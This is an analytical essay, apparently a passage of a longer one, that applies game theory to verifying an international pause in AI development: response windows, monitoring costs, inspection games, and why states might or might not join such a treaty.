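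The follower doesn't catch up four times as fast, because it gets much of its progress by learning from the leader. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, however many chips the follower has. At first, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to close the last of the gap mostly through its own research, which more chips do speed up.

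| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Highest cost both will accept | Payoff from joining at a cost of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 47.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 40.1 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 33.7 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 27.8 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 22.5 | 0.70 |

If verification costs 27, the states need a window of at least 6.89 months, and after month 18.9 the window is shorter than that. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but the states would rather race than pay for verification. The difference between the two states' best models stays the same throughout the pause, so a government that watched only this difference would not notice that it was running out of time to respond.

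A slow response also shortens the window. In the baseline, the leader can restart as soon as it learns of a violation. If restarting takes one month, the last date when both states support the pause moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it takes two months, that date moves to month 10.9. Governments can therefore extend the window by preparing their response in advance, even if inspection costs stay the same. If monitoring cost half as much, a government that needs two months to restart could still support the pause until month 25.4.

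These dates depend heavily on how fast compute is assumed to grow. If it doubled every three months instead of six, the states would stop supporting the pause after month 10.9. If it grew more slowly, they would support the pause for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will expand compute more cautiously because returns are uncertain, and that larger projects will take longer to complete. That forecast covers compute for AI development in general, not the chips a country would hold during a pause. A pause might discourage companies from buying chips for models they may not train, but Gan takes the growth of compute as given.

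The cost per unit of monitoring might also rise during the pause, although Gan holds it constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that monitoring will cost more as it covers more computation, and that inspectors will probably have to cover much more over time. In an extreme case, the cost would double every six months, along with compute. It would reach 54 by month 6, when the highest cost both states would accept is about 40, and an agreement that could have lasted almost 19 months would end in less than six. The cost would rise less if inspectors could check large data centres more cheaply per chip.

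Gan's response window also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in a simulation where the follower cheats from the beginning and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it to coerce its rival before the rival recovers.

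The starting positions are judgments rather than measurements. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that the follower might be about six months behind and need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model of AI development to domestic regulation, where a regulator wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of any delay. Using one model for both questions makes the results easier to compare but does not test the model's assumptions. When Gan gives the two states more similar computing power, the window is shorter from the start.

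### What an investment in cheaper monitoring is worth

Gan's game has no stage in which anyone invests in better verification, but the threshold can be used to value such an investment. The investment changes participation only if it lowers the cost of verification from above the threshold to the threshold or below. If the threshold were 47 and the current cost 54, a project that reduced the cost to 48 would not change participation by itself, although it might be a useful first step.

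Nobody knows where the threshold is, because it depends on how two governments value outcomes that have never occurred. Small changes in those values change the threshold a lot. With a 12-month window and the other payoffs unchanged, lowering the payoff of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.8 raises the threshold from 47 to about 99, and raising it to 3.6 lowers the threshold to about 33. If only the payoff of mutual restraint changes, from 2.5 to 2.2, the threshold falls to about 24.

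The current cost is equally uncertain. Engineers can estimate the price of an instrument in dollars, but η measures the cost of a given chance of detection as a share of what a state gains from an agreement. A pilot data centre like the one the Institute for Progress proposes could show what a given chance of detection costs in dollars, but not how much a government would pay for it.

A funder therefore has to consider how likely each response window is, because it must invest before anyone knows how long the window will be. The two states will know by the time they negotiate. Suppose the window is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 12 months, and the other values are Gan's. The table shows how much better off each state would be than in the race. Zero means that the states don't join.

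| Response window (months) | Threshold cost | Gain at a cost of 54 | Gain at a cost of 27 | Gain at a cost of 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 31.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 47.0 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Reducing the verification cost from 54 to 27 raises the chance of an agreement from zero to two in three. Reducing it again to 13.5 makes an agreement certain, which adds only half as much participation. Yet the second reduction benefits each state more, by an average of 0.43 points compared with 0.28 for the first, mainly because it saves the states money in cases where they would have joined at a cost of 27.

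A country outside the agreement would rank the two investments in the opposite order. In Gan's payoffs, the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent if both states race and 10 percent if both pause. An outsider shares that danger but doesn't pay for the inspections. Reducing the cost to 27 lowers the expected probability of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent, and a further reduction to 13.5 lowers the probability to 10 percent.

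This difference gives outsiders a reason to pay for research that the two rivals might neglect. When the cost falls just below the threshold, the two states gain almost nothing, because monitoring still uses up nearly all the benefit of restraint, but the danger to everyone else immediately falls by 30 percentage points. A philanthropic foundation or a third country might value a project that barely crosses the threshold much more than the United States or China would.

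Changing the terms of the agreement can also make states willing to pay for verification. Gan considers a pause during which the follower commits to do as much safety research as the leader, and the states verify both the research and the pause. Simulations suggest this would reduce the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by 32 percent. Applied to the assumed 10 percent risk, the reduction raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 2.5 to about 2.6. At a verification cost of 27, the states would then support the pause until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

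The same commitment raises the threshold at the start of the pause from 47 to about 60, so states facing a cost of 54 would join even if the technology got no cheaper. Verifying the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but Gan calculates that the pause would still last longer than without the commitment as long as the cost per unit stayed below 34.2, which is 27 percent above the baseline.

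### Affordable monitoring does not guarantee an agreement

Racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game even when monitoring is cheap enough for both states to cooperate. If a state joins at the baseline cost and pauses while its rival cheats, inspectors have a 32 percent chance of warning it in time to restart and get 1.0. Otherwise it gets 0.6. Before monitoring costs, pausing therefore has an expected payoff of about 0.73, compared with 1.0 for racing, so a state that expects its rival to cheat races too. Each state is then left with 0.14 after paying 0.86 for inspections, which is much worse than never having joined. A state that expects this outcome refuses to join, however much it wants its rival to pause. Roussel and colleagues find the same obstacle in the cases where both states prefer a mutual pause but neither trusts the other to keep to it.

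A different model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), supports the idea of a threshold. In it, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm learns of its rival's internal progress only after a fixed delay. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races unnoticed for four months gains a lead equal to two months of development at top speed. Its rival can start racing after finding out, but the lead remains.

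Faster detection helps only at intermediate levels of risk. The firms cannot sustain restraint when the risk is low, however short the delay, and can sustain it when the risk is high, however long the delay. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is no longer than a certain limit, so an investment in faster detection matters only if it brings the delay within that limit. As in Gan's game, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every delay. Fudenberg and Koh think that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but their model includes no cost of monitoring and so has no equivalent of Gan's limit on what a state will pay.

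Improving monitoring can at first make restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that can stop development only once and permanently, and that learn a rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. When this suspicion is moderate, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. Faster news may destroy it, because a firm then loses less by continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Once news is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.

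This reversal doesn't occur in Gan's game, where more monitoring at the same price can only help. The states in that game agree to pause together, and inspectors look for violations. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* have no agreement, and each watches for a rival to stop. Gan's result is therefore more relevant to a treaty that starts on a fixed date than to a pause that each side begins when it sees the other stop.

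False alarms would reduce the value of an agreement, but Gan assumes that every finding is true. If harmless activity caused one pause in ten to collapse into a race, mutual restraint would be worth 2.35 points instead of 2.5 (0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35), before subtracting the cost of monitoring. Gan also assumes that both states learn of every finding. In practice, an intelligence agency might hesitate to share a finding because doing so could expose its sources.

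The cost in Gan's model covers only the resources spent on inspection, not the loss of secrets. If giving inspectors the developer's code halved the price of inspection, η would fall from 54 to 27 and both states would join in the model, even if the loss of secrets made the agreement unacceptable in practice. The states also pay for a fixed intensity of inspection before either can cheat, so they cannot sign the agreement and then save money by inspecting less.

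## Inspecting and cheating when neither is certain

A treaty could give a state the right to inspect and let it decide, after signing, whether each inspection is worth the cost, whereas Gan's model fixes the amount of monitoring in advance. If the state's rival has obeyed for years, inspecting starts to look like a waste of money, but the rival may start to cheat once inspections stop.

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models in which an inspector checks whether another party meets a legal obligation that it may want to break. The earliest ones, from the 1960s, dealt with a ban on nuclear tests. Later models dealt with the NPT and then with the missile, troop and chemical weapons treaties negotiated from the mid-1980s.

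### Why neither side settles on one action

Suppose a treaty caps training compute and lets one state inspect the other's data centres once a month. The inspecting state loses 2 points (k) for each inspection, which catches a violation with probability 0.8 (d). If a violation goes undetected, the inspecting state loses 10 points (L) and the violator gains 4 (G). If inspectors catch the violation, the violator loses 6 points (P), for example through sanctions, and the inspecting state loses only the 2 points for the inspection. These points are illustrative, and their scale differs from Gan's.

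| Payoffs (inspecting state, inspected state) | Inspected state obeys | Inspected state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspects** | −2, 0 | −4, −4 |
| **Doesn't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

If inspections were certain, the inspected state would obey, because cheating would lose it 4 points on average (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6). But if the inspected state is certain to obey, the inspecting state can save 2 points by not inspecting. The inspected state would then cheat, and the inspecting state would want to inspect again to reduce its loss from 10 points to 4. One state would therefore always want to change its choice, whatever fixed choices the two make.

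The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each state's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. Let q be the probability of cheating. An inspection saves the inspecting state q × d × L on average, so it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when this equals the cost k:

q = k/(dL) = 2/(0.8 × 10) = 25 percent.

Let p be the probability of inspection. Inspectors then catch a violation with probability pd. Cheating is worth no more than obeying when (1 − pd) × G = pd × P, which gives

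p = G/(d(G + P)) = 4/(0.8 × 10) = 50 percent.

These formulas do not hold for all values. If an inspection cost more than 8 points, the inspecting state would never inspect. If inspections caught fewer than 40 percent of violations, even constant inspection would not deter cheating.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill 1991) models an inspected state that knows how much it would gain by cheating and cheats if the gain is above a certain level. The inspecting state doesn't know the gain, so it can only estimate the probability of cheating. A 25 percent chance of cheating therefore doesn't require a government to decide by lottery.

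In the example, each state's probability of inspecting or cheating depends mostly on the other's payoffs. When the penalty for cheating rises from 6 to 16, the inspecting state halves its inspection rate, from 50 to 25 percent, and cheating stays at 25 percent. This result depends on the inspecting state knowing exactly how tempted its rival is. In O'Neill's model, where it doesn't know, a heavier penalty does reduce cheating.

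### Cheaper inspections and the decision to join

If the cost of an inspection falls from 2 points to 1, the probability of cheating halves from 25 to 12.5 percent, and the inspection rate stays at 50 percent. If the probability of cheating stayed at 25 percent, an inspection would save 2 points on average and cost only 1, so the inspecting state would inspect every month. The inspected state anticipates this and cheats less, until an inspection again saves on average only what it costs.

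The inspecting state's expected loss is k/d, which falls from 2.5 points to 1.25. At the higher cost, it spends an average of 1 point on inspections and loses 1.5 to undetected violations. At the lower cost, these figures are 0.5 and 0.75. More than half of the benefit thus comes from the inspected state violating less often, so an estimate that counted only the money saved on inspections would leave out most of the benefit.

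Suppose an agreement that its rival always obeyed would be worth 2 points more to the inspecting state than no agreement. The state refuses to join when it expects to lose 2.5 points and joins when it expects to lose 1.25. It will accept an inspection cost of at most 1.6 points. As in Gan's game, an investment changes whether the state joins only if it brings the inspection cost below a threshold, but here a state that joins still expects its rival to cheat one month in eight.

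The inspected state gains nothing from the lower cost of inspections. In equilibrium it does equally well by obeying or cheating, and its payoff from obeying is the same whatever its rival spends on inspections. Each visit may also harm it, for example by interrupting work or exposing secrets. This harm doesn't change the equilibrium probabilities, because the state suffers it whether it obeys or cheats, but it can keep the state from joining. If a visit does 4.5 points of harm, inspections at a 50 percent rate do an average of 2.25 points of harm a month. A state that values restraint at 2 points will then refuse to join until inspections become less intrusive or less frequent.

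Arms-control treaties often make each state both inspector and inspected. As Beaumont, Evans and colleagues point out in *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control*, a state must weigh what it would learn about its rival from a technique against the harm of having the same technique used on itself. If each visit does 1 point of harm, a state in both roles expects to lose 3 points when inspections cost 2, and 1.75 when they cost 1. It values restraint at 2 points, so it joins only with the cheaper method. If each visit does 2 points of harm, it expects to lose 2.25 points even with the cheaper method, so it stays out.

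### Better detection

Making inspections more accurate has different effects from making them cheaper. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) derived propositions about how better verification changes how likely states are to cheat and how they use the technology. He described several of these results as paradoxes, including that states use verification technology less often when it is better.

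The example supports his claim if "better" means more likely to catch a violation. Raising d from 0.8 to 1, with the cost of an inspection still at 2, reduces the inspection rate from 50 to 40 percent. Cheating falls from 25 to 20 percent, and the inspecting state's expected loss falls from 2.5 to 2.0, which leaves it indifferent about joining. Lowering the cost instead leaves the inspection rate unchanged.

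Inspections become rarer because deterrence depends on the overall chance that inspectors catch a violation, pd, which in equilibrium equals G/(G + P), or 40 percent. A perfect instrument provides that chance with fewer visits. Cheaper or more accurate inspection reduces the number of violations without raising the proportion that inspectors catch, so a count of successful inspections would be a poor measure of either investment.

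The inspected state has more reason to want accurate inspections than cheap ones. If each visit does it 4.5 points of harm, reducing the inspection rate to 40 percent lowers its average loss from 2.25 to 1.8 points, and it joins. This assumes the new instrument is no more intrusive, since 25 percent more harm per visit would eliminate the benefit. The inspecting state would give up at most 2.5 points for a perfect inspection, because at that point its expected loss returns to its original level.

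The example leaves out false alarms. O'Neill includes them and finds a case in which a better instrument increases cheating. The old instrument indicates guilt in 44 percent of violations and in 20 percent of cases where the other side obeyed, while the new one does so in 46 and 10 percent. The inspecting government sometimes makes an accusation with the old instrument even when the reading indicates innocence, but it is more cautious with the new one. Its rate of false accusations falls from about 24 to 10 percent, but it also becomes slightly less likely to accuse an actual cheat, and the probability of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent.

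Both governments are still better off. The inspecting state's expected payoff rises from 0.133 to 0.154, and the inspected state's rises from 0.067 to 0.077. A better instrument can therefore make both states more willing to join while making compliance slightly worse.

In another of O'Neill's examples, a much better instrument reduces cheating from 53 to 12 percent. But when it indicates a violation, the inspecting government should be only 50 percent sure that one occurred, compared with 63 percent under the old instrument, because cheating is then so rare that many of the alarms are false. O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. A government that insisted on this could reject the better instrument.

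### Committing to an inspection rate

A state may be able to deter cheating without cheaper technology. In the example, cheating occurs because the inspecting state is free to skip inspections. If it could bind itself to inspect half the time, its rival would gain nothing by cheating, and at a slightly higher rate the rival would lose by it. The mathematician Michael Maschler studied this arrangement in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) gives a general proof that the inspected state obeys with certainty when the inspecting state commits to the same inspection rate it would use without a commitment.

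With commitment, the inspecting state loses only the cost of its inspections, which averages 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Without commitment, it loses more, 1.25 points, even if each inspection costs half as much. Commitment also raises the highest inspection cost the state will accept from 1.6 to 4 points.

| Inspection regime | Probability of cheating | Probability of inspection | Inspecting state's expected loss | Does it join if it values restraint at 2? |
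|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 2, detection 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 2.5 | No |
| Cost 1, detection 0.8 | 12.5% | 50% | 1.25 | Yes |
| Cost 2, detection 1 | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | Indifferent |
| Cost 2, detection 0.8, with commitment | 0% | 50% | 1.0 | Yes |
| Cost 1, detection 0.8, with commitment | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | Yes |

Commitment is especially useful when discovering a violation does little to reduce the damage. Suppose a timely finding lets the inspecting state avoid only half of its 10-point loss. Without commitment, inspections become less worthwhile, so the probability of cheating rises to 50 percent and the expected loss to 5. With commitment, the loss stays at 1 because the penalty still deters the inspected state from cheating.

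A commitment to inspect is hard to keep because, once its rival is obeying, the inspecting state can save money by quietly skipping inspections, and a rival that expects this will cheat. O'Neill therefore prefers not to assume that governments can commit unless someone can identify a political mechanism that holds them to it. He is referring to a promise to accuse a rival whenever the evidence passes a set level, even if the government believes the rival is innocent. A promise to inspect seems easier to enforce, since the parties could pay an independent inspectorate in advance and give neither government control of its schedule.

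Von Stengel describes using a randomising device, such as a roulette wheel, to decide when to inspect, with odds that the other side can verify. Counting visits would be a weak substitute, because a low count wouldn't prove that the inspecting state had broken its promise. A state that honestly inspected with 50 percent probability each month would still make three or fewer visits in about 7 percent of years. The draw must happen after the inspected state can no longer change its plans for that month.

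In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) regard commitment by the inspector as a natural part of these games, because an inspector can openly announce its plans, while a state that has promised to obey can hardly announce that it will cheat. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the idea to inspections that can produce false alarms. They assume that inspectors tell the inspected party their procedures beforehand, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party will obey.

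Committing to a fixed inspection rate can substitute for cheaper technology for the inspecting state, but it doesn't help the inspected state. Von Stengel proves that the inspected state gets the same payoff with or without the commitment, and in the example it receives just as many visits. If it stays out of an agreement because each visit does too much harm, the commitment won't persuade it to join.

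### A fixed number of inspections

A treaty can also allow a fixed number of inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on such a number, but argued over whether it should be seven or three a year. According to O'Neill, that dispute prompted the first game-theoretical work on verification. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) analysed how to use a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests.

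Suppose there will be two suspicious tremors and the inspecting state may investigate only one. Its rival gains 1 point from a secret test that escapes detection and loses 1 if inspectors investigate the tremor it causes. If the inspecting state uses its inspection on the first tremor, the rival can safely test at the second. If it saves the inspection, it can prevent a test at the second tremor but not at the first. In equilibrium, it investigates the first tremor with probability one-third, and the rival expects to gain a third of a point whether it tests at the first tremor or waits to see if the inspection is used.

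With n tremors, m inspections and at most one secret test, the rival's expected gain in Dresher's game is the number of ways to choose m tremors out of n − 1, divided by the number of ways to choose m or fewer out of n. If there are 12 suspicious tremors a year, the rival's expected gain is 165/299, or 0.55 points, with three inspections and 330/3,302, or 0.10 points, with seven. The difference between the Soviet and American offers would therefore have mattered a great deal in this simplified setting, although real seismic evidence was less clear-cut.

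Cheaper inspections could help here by letting the parties agree on more of them. If halving the cost of each inspection let them hold six instead of three, the expected gain from a secret test would fall from 0.55 to 0.18. In the data-centre example, by contrast, the inspecting state did not inspect more often when inspections became cheaper.

Even in von Stengel's version with commitment, a state facing a fixed number of inspections obeys while any remain and cheats once they run out. He suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device. The parties would then not know in advance which inspection was the last, so there would be no obvious safe time to cheat.

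### Trusting a partner enough not to verify

All these calculations assume that the other state would cheat if it could get away with it and obey if inspections made cheating unprofitable. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, allows for two other possibilities. A "violator" cheats whatever the inspector does, and a "complier" obeys even without inspections. Only the remaining "deterrable" type changes its behaviour because of verification. The inspecting state has to estimate the probability that its partner is of each type.

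Weissenberger's example is a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. The inspecting state measures each explosion and accuses its partner if the reading exceeds a level it has chosen. If it chooses a lower level, it catches more violations but also makes more false accusations, which are the only cost of verification in his model. He assumes that the inspecting state can commit to its chosen level.

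Suppose first that the partner can't be a violator. Weissenberger scores accepted compliance as 1 and an undetected violation as 0. If verifying a compliant partner leads to a false accusation 20 percent of the time, and a false accusation scores 0.7, verification lowers the average score by (1 − 0.7) × 0.2 = 0.06. Without verification, a deterrable partner would cheat and the score would fall from 1 to 0. The inspecting state should therefore verify strictly enough to deter cheating if it thinks its partner is more than 6 percent likely to be deterrable. Below that, accepting everything is better than verifying this strictly.

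The inspecting state may do better still with a compromise, accusing only after very high readings. This would deter nobody, but it would catch some violations and cause few false alarms. Weissenberger finds that, with no violators, not verifying at all is the best policy only if deterrable partners are rare enough and accusing a cheat leaves the inspecting state no better off than letting the violation pass.

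If the partner could only be a complier or a violator, verification would deter nobody, and its value would depend on what the inspecting state could do after catching a violation. Suppose a detected violation scores 0.3, inspectors catch 80 percent of violations, and the other values are unchanged. Verifying is then better than accepting everything if the partner is more than 20 percent likely to be a violator. If instead the partner is certainly not a complier and very likely a violator, the inspecting state does best to assume a violation every time, which Weissenberger considers equivalent to having no treaty.

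He wrote as the Cold War was ending, when some American specialists were arguing for less verification because they saw Soviet intentions as less threatening. His model supports their argument if the rival is likely enough to be a complier, but a government can also use it to account for the possibility that the rival's new attitude won't last.

In the data-centre example, the cost of inspection also doesn't affect whether a state joins if it trusts its partner enough. Suppose the inspected state is either a complier or deterrable, and the inspecting state can't commit to an inspection rate. If the inspecting state thinks there is less than a 20 percent chance that its partner is deterrable, it expects to lose less than 2 points even without inspections, so it joins whatever they cost. Above 20 percent, it refuses when an inspection costs 2 points but joins when the investment lowers that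 to 1.

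## Joining when the other state may stay out

A state that accepts inspection may find that its rival never joins. The argument excludes this possibility in its fifth premise, which is that each state expects the other to join. A government has some reason to doubt that, because it may have to pass laws, register chips and prepare data centres for inspectors before its rival has committed to anything.

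A small game shows how this doubt changes the effect of lower verification costs. Two states decide at the same time whether to join. A state that joins pays the verification cost, v, and gets b if the other joins too or u if it doesn't. A state that stays out gets 0 if the other also stays out, and t if the other joins, because it then benefits from its rival's restraint without restraining itself. The numbers below are illustrative, and their scale differs from Gan's.

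| Payoff to one state | Rival joins | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **State joins** | b − v | u − v |
| **State stays out** | t | 0 |

### The formula and its change of sign

Suppose a state thinks that its rival will join with probability p. On average, joining is worth pb + (1 − p)u − v, and staying out is worth pt. The two are equal when

p = (u − v)/(t + u − b).

In the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium, each state joins with this probability. The states randomize over joining, not over inspecting and cheating. The formula applies only when it gives a number between 0 and 1.

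A lower verification cost can raise or lower the equilibrium probability that a state joins, depending on the other payoffs. Before verification costs, a state gains b − t by joining if its rival joins, and u if its rival stays out. If b − t is larger than u, a state has more reason to join when its rival does, and a lower cost reduces the probability. If u is larger, it has less reason to join when its rival does, and a lower cost increases the probability.

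| | Verification cost | Probability that each joins | Probability that both join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** joining pays only if the other joins (b = 5, t = 2, u = 0) | 2 | 67% | 44% |
| | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| **Case B:** each would rather the other bore the burden (b = 5, t = 4, u = 3) | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| | 1.5 | 75% | 56% |

In Case A, halving the cost of verification also halves the probability that each state joins. If this were a forecast, funding cheaper verification would make states less likely to join.

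### The confidence a state needs before joining

In Case A, joining gains a state 3 points over staying out if its rival joins and nothing if its rival stays out. The state bears the verification cost v either way, so it should join if 3p is greater than v, where p is the probability that its rival joins. This means p must be above two-thirds when v is 2 and above one-third when v is 1. For a government that puts p at 50 percent, staying out is worth 1 point. Joining is worth an average of 0.5 points when v is 2, so the government stays out, and 1.5 points when v is 1, so it joins.

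The mixed equilibrium lies exactly at this confidence threshold, which makes it a tipping point. Estimates that start above or below it move further away and do not return. Suppose the threshold is 67 percent. If both states put the chance that the other will join at 70 percent, both join, and each becomes more confident after seeing the other do so. If both put it at 60 percent, both stay out and become more pessimistic.

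In *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, Echenique and Edlin (2004) prove that this happens in a broad class of games where one player's move encourages others to make the same move. They assume that players do what seems best given their beliefs, and that players who see more of an action come to expect more of it. They call mixed equilibria in such games bad predictions. Their proof concerns games that players repeat many times, whereas a state rarely decides twice whether to join the same treaty. Two governments could still learn about each other in this way through a series of smaller agreements.

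Lower verification costs therefore make joining easier in Case A. If every level of confidence were equally likely, cutting the cost from 2 to 1 would raise the chance that a given state joins from one-third to two-thirds. The mixed equilibrium moves in the opposite direction.

Even if verification were free, a state might need some confidence that the other would join. Case A assumes that a state joining alone loses only the cost of verification. If it also restrained its own AI development and fell behind, u might be −2. The threshold would then be (v + 2)/5, which is 80 percent at a verification cost of 2, 60 percent at a cost of 1, and 40 percent at no cost.

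### Taking the mixed equilibrium as a prediction

Some theorists do use mixed equilibria to predict who joins a treaty. *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) gives several reasons for doing so. Negotiations have uncertain results, and a former American negotiator, Richard Benedick, has complained that academics treat them as mechanical. Identical countries have no obvious way to decide which of them will join. The probabilities can also represent small private differences between governments, as the game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1973, much as they do in O'Neill's model of cheating.

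This reading implies that a lower verification cost does harm in Case A. Each state's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is 2p, which falls from 1.33 to 0.67 when the cost falls from 2 to 1.

For that to happen, cheaper inspections would have to make each government more pessimistic about its rival, by just enough to cancel its own saving. It seems more natural to expect a rival facing lower costs to be readier to join. The problem of settling who joins doesn't arise in Case A either, since both states want to make the same choice. Harsanyi's argument also requires the private differences to be small. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that if governments are uncertain enough about each other's costs, the only equilibrium may be one in which everybody arms.

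### When each would rather the other joined

Case B is a game of chicken. At a cost of 2, a state gets 1 if it joins alone and 0 if neither state joins, so it prefers joining alone to having no agreement. But it gets 4 if only its rival joins, compared with 3 if both join. This might describe a shared burden such as a monitoring network, which one state would build by itself if it had to. It fits a limit on AI training less well, because a state that limits itself alone usually falls behind.

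Cutting the cost to 1.5 makes joining more attractive. For a state to remain indifferent between joining and staying out, its rival must become more likely to join, which makes staying out more attractive too. The probability of joining rises from 50 to 75 percent, and each state's expected payoff rises from 2 to 3.

This prediction is better than the one in Case A, but still shaky. If both states overestimate each other's willingness to join, both stay out, see their mistake and become more willing to join. But if one state overestimates and the other underestimates, they gradually move towards an arrangement in which one always joins and the other never does. Cutting the cost from 2 to 1.5 then leaves the number of members at one. Both are certain to join only if the cost falls below 1, because joining a willing partner is then worth more than the 4 points from staying out.

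Hong and Karp's model is the closest published one of investment before a mixed joining decision, but it concerns the cost of reducing pollution rather than verification. Countries first choose whether to invest in technology that makes reducing pollution cheaper, and each then joins a climate treaty with some probability. Members reduce pollution only if enough countries have joined to make it worthwhile. As in Case B, a country would rather leave the work to others. Hong and Karp find conditions under which more investment leads to more joining and leaves every country better off. If countries choose with certainty, the model gives the opposite result, because fewer members are needed to make reducing pollution worthwhile when it is cheaper.

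In both the formula for two states and the climate model, the predicted effect of an investment can thus change sign depending on which kind of equilibrium the theorist selects. The confidence threshold avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about how likely the rival is to join.

### A cost cut that changes the kind of game

Suppose that b = 5, t = 4 and u = 0, so that staying out while the rival joins is more tempting than in Case A. The cost is 2. If the rival joins, a state gets 3 by joining and 4 by staying out. If the rival stays out, the state gets −2 by joining and 0 by staying out. Staying out is better in both cases, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would stay out even if it were certain that its rival would join.

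At a verification cost of 0.5, joining is worth 4.5 if the other state also joins, and staying out is still worth 4. Each state now wants to join if it is more than 50 percent confident that the other will.

| Verification cost | Confidence needed to join |
|---|---|
| 2 | No confidence is enough |
| 1.1 | No confidence is enough |
| 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 25% |

The change occurs when the cost equals b − t, which is 1. An investment that reduces the cost from 2 to 1.1 has no effect on joining, and one that reduces it to 0.9 helps only states that already trust each other almost completely.

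*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that verification, unlike commitment, does not change a game's payoffs, since each side would still defect if the other did. The ideal process it describes costs nothing and reveals only whether a state complies. When joiners have to pay for verification, the cost does affect their payoffs, and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where trust is enough. But the paper's warning still applies after the cost has fallen to 0.5, because a state that expects its rival to stay out will stay out too.

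Enough fear of the technology can also change the game the countries are playing, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c because it raises the risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other still arrives first with probability x, which is less than one-half. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), minus c for the added danger.

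If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, that advantage is worth 2 points. When the danger subtracts 1 point, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When it subtracts 3, each prefers to hold back if the other does, but mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues conclude that verification can then provide the needed reassurance, but they leave out its cost.

### How mistrust spreads

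A small chance of facing a hostile rival can keep two well-meaning states out of an agreement. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, most governments would prefer that nobody armed, but a few would arm whatever their rival did. The risk of facing one of those few leads slightly more peaceful governments to arm as a precaution. That gives governments that are more peaceful still a reason to arm, and so on.

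Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give a simpler version that is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose a government loses 10 points if it stays unarmed and its rival arms, and gains 1 point if it arms and its rival doesn't. Arming also has a cost that only the government itself knows, and every cost between 0 and 12 is equally likely. One government in 12 has a cost below 1 and always arms. Fear of facing such a government makes every government with a cost below 1.75 arm. That increases the fear of facing an armed rival, so governments with higher costs arm too, until all those with costs below 4 do, a third of the total. It stops there partly because one government in six has a cost above 10 and would never arm. If the highest possible cost were 9, there would be no such governments, and all of them would arm, even though only one in nine would do so whatever its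 rival did.

Private verification costs can have the same effect in the joining game. Suppose the payoffs are those of Case A and each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 5. Half of all possible states have costs below 3 and would join if they were sure the other state would too. But each state knows there is at most a 50 percent chance that the other will join, and at 50 percent confidence only states with costs below 1.5, an eighth of the total, will join. At 12.5 percent confidence, a state would join only if its cost were below 0.375. No state has a cost that low, so none joins.

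If an investment halves every state's costs, to between 0.5 and 2.5, a state with any cost in that range would join if it were sure the other would too. Both states joining is then an equilibrium, and they reach it if each starts out more than 50 percent confident that the other will join. Below that level, mistrust spreads as before.

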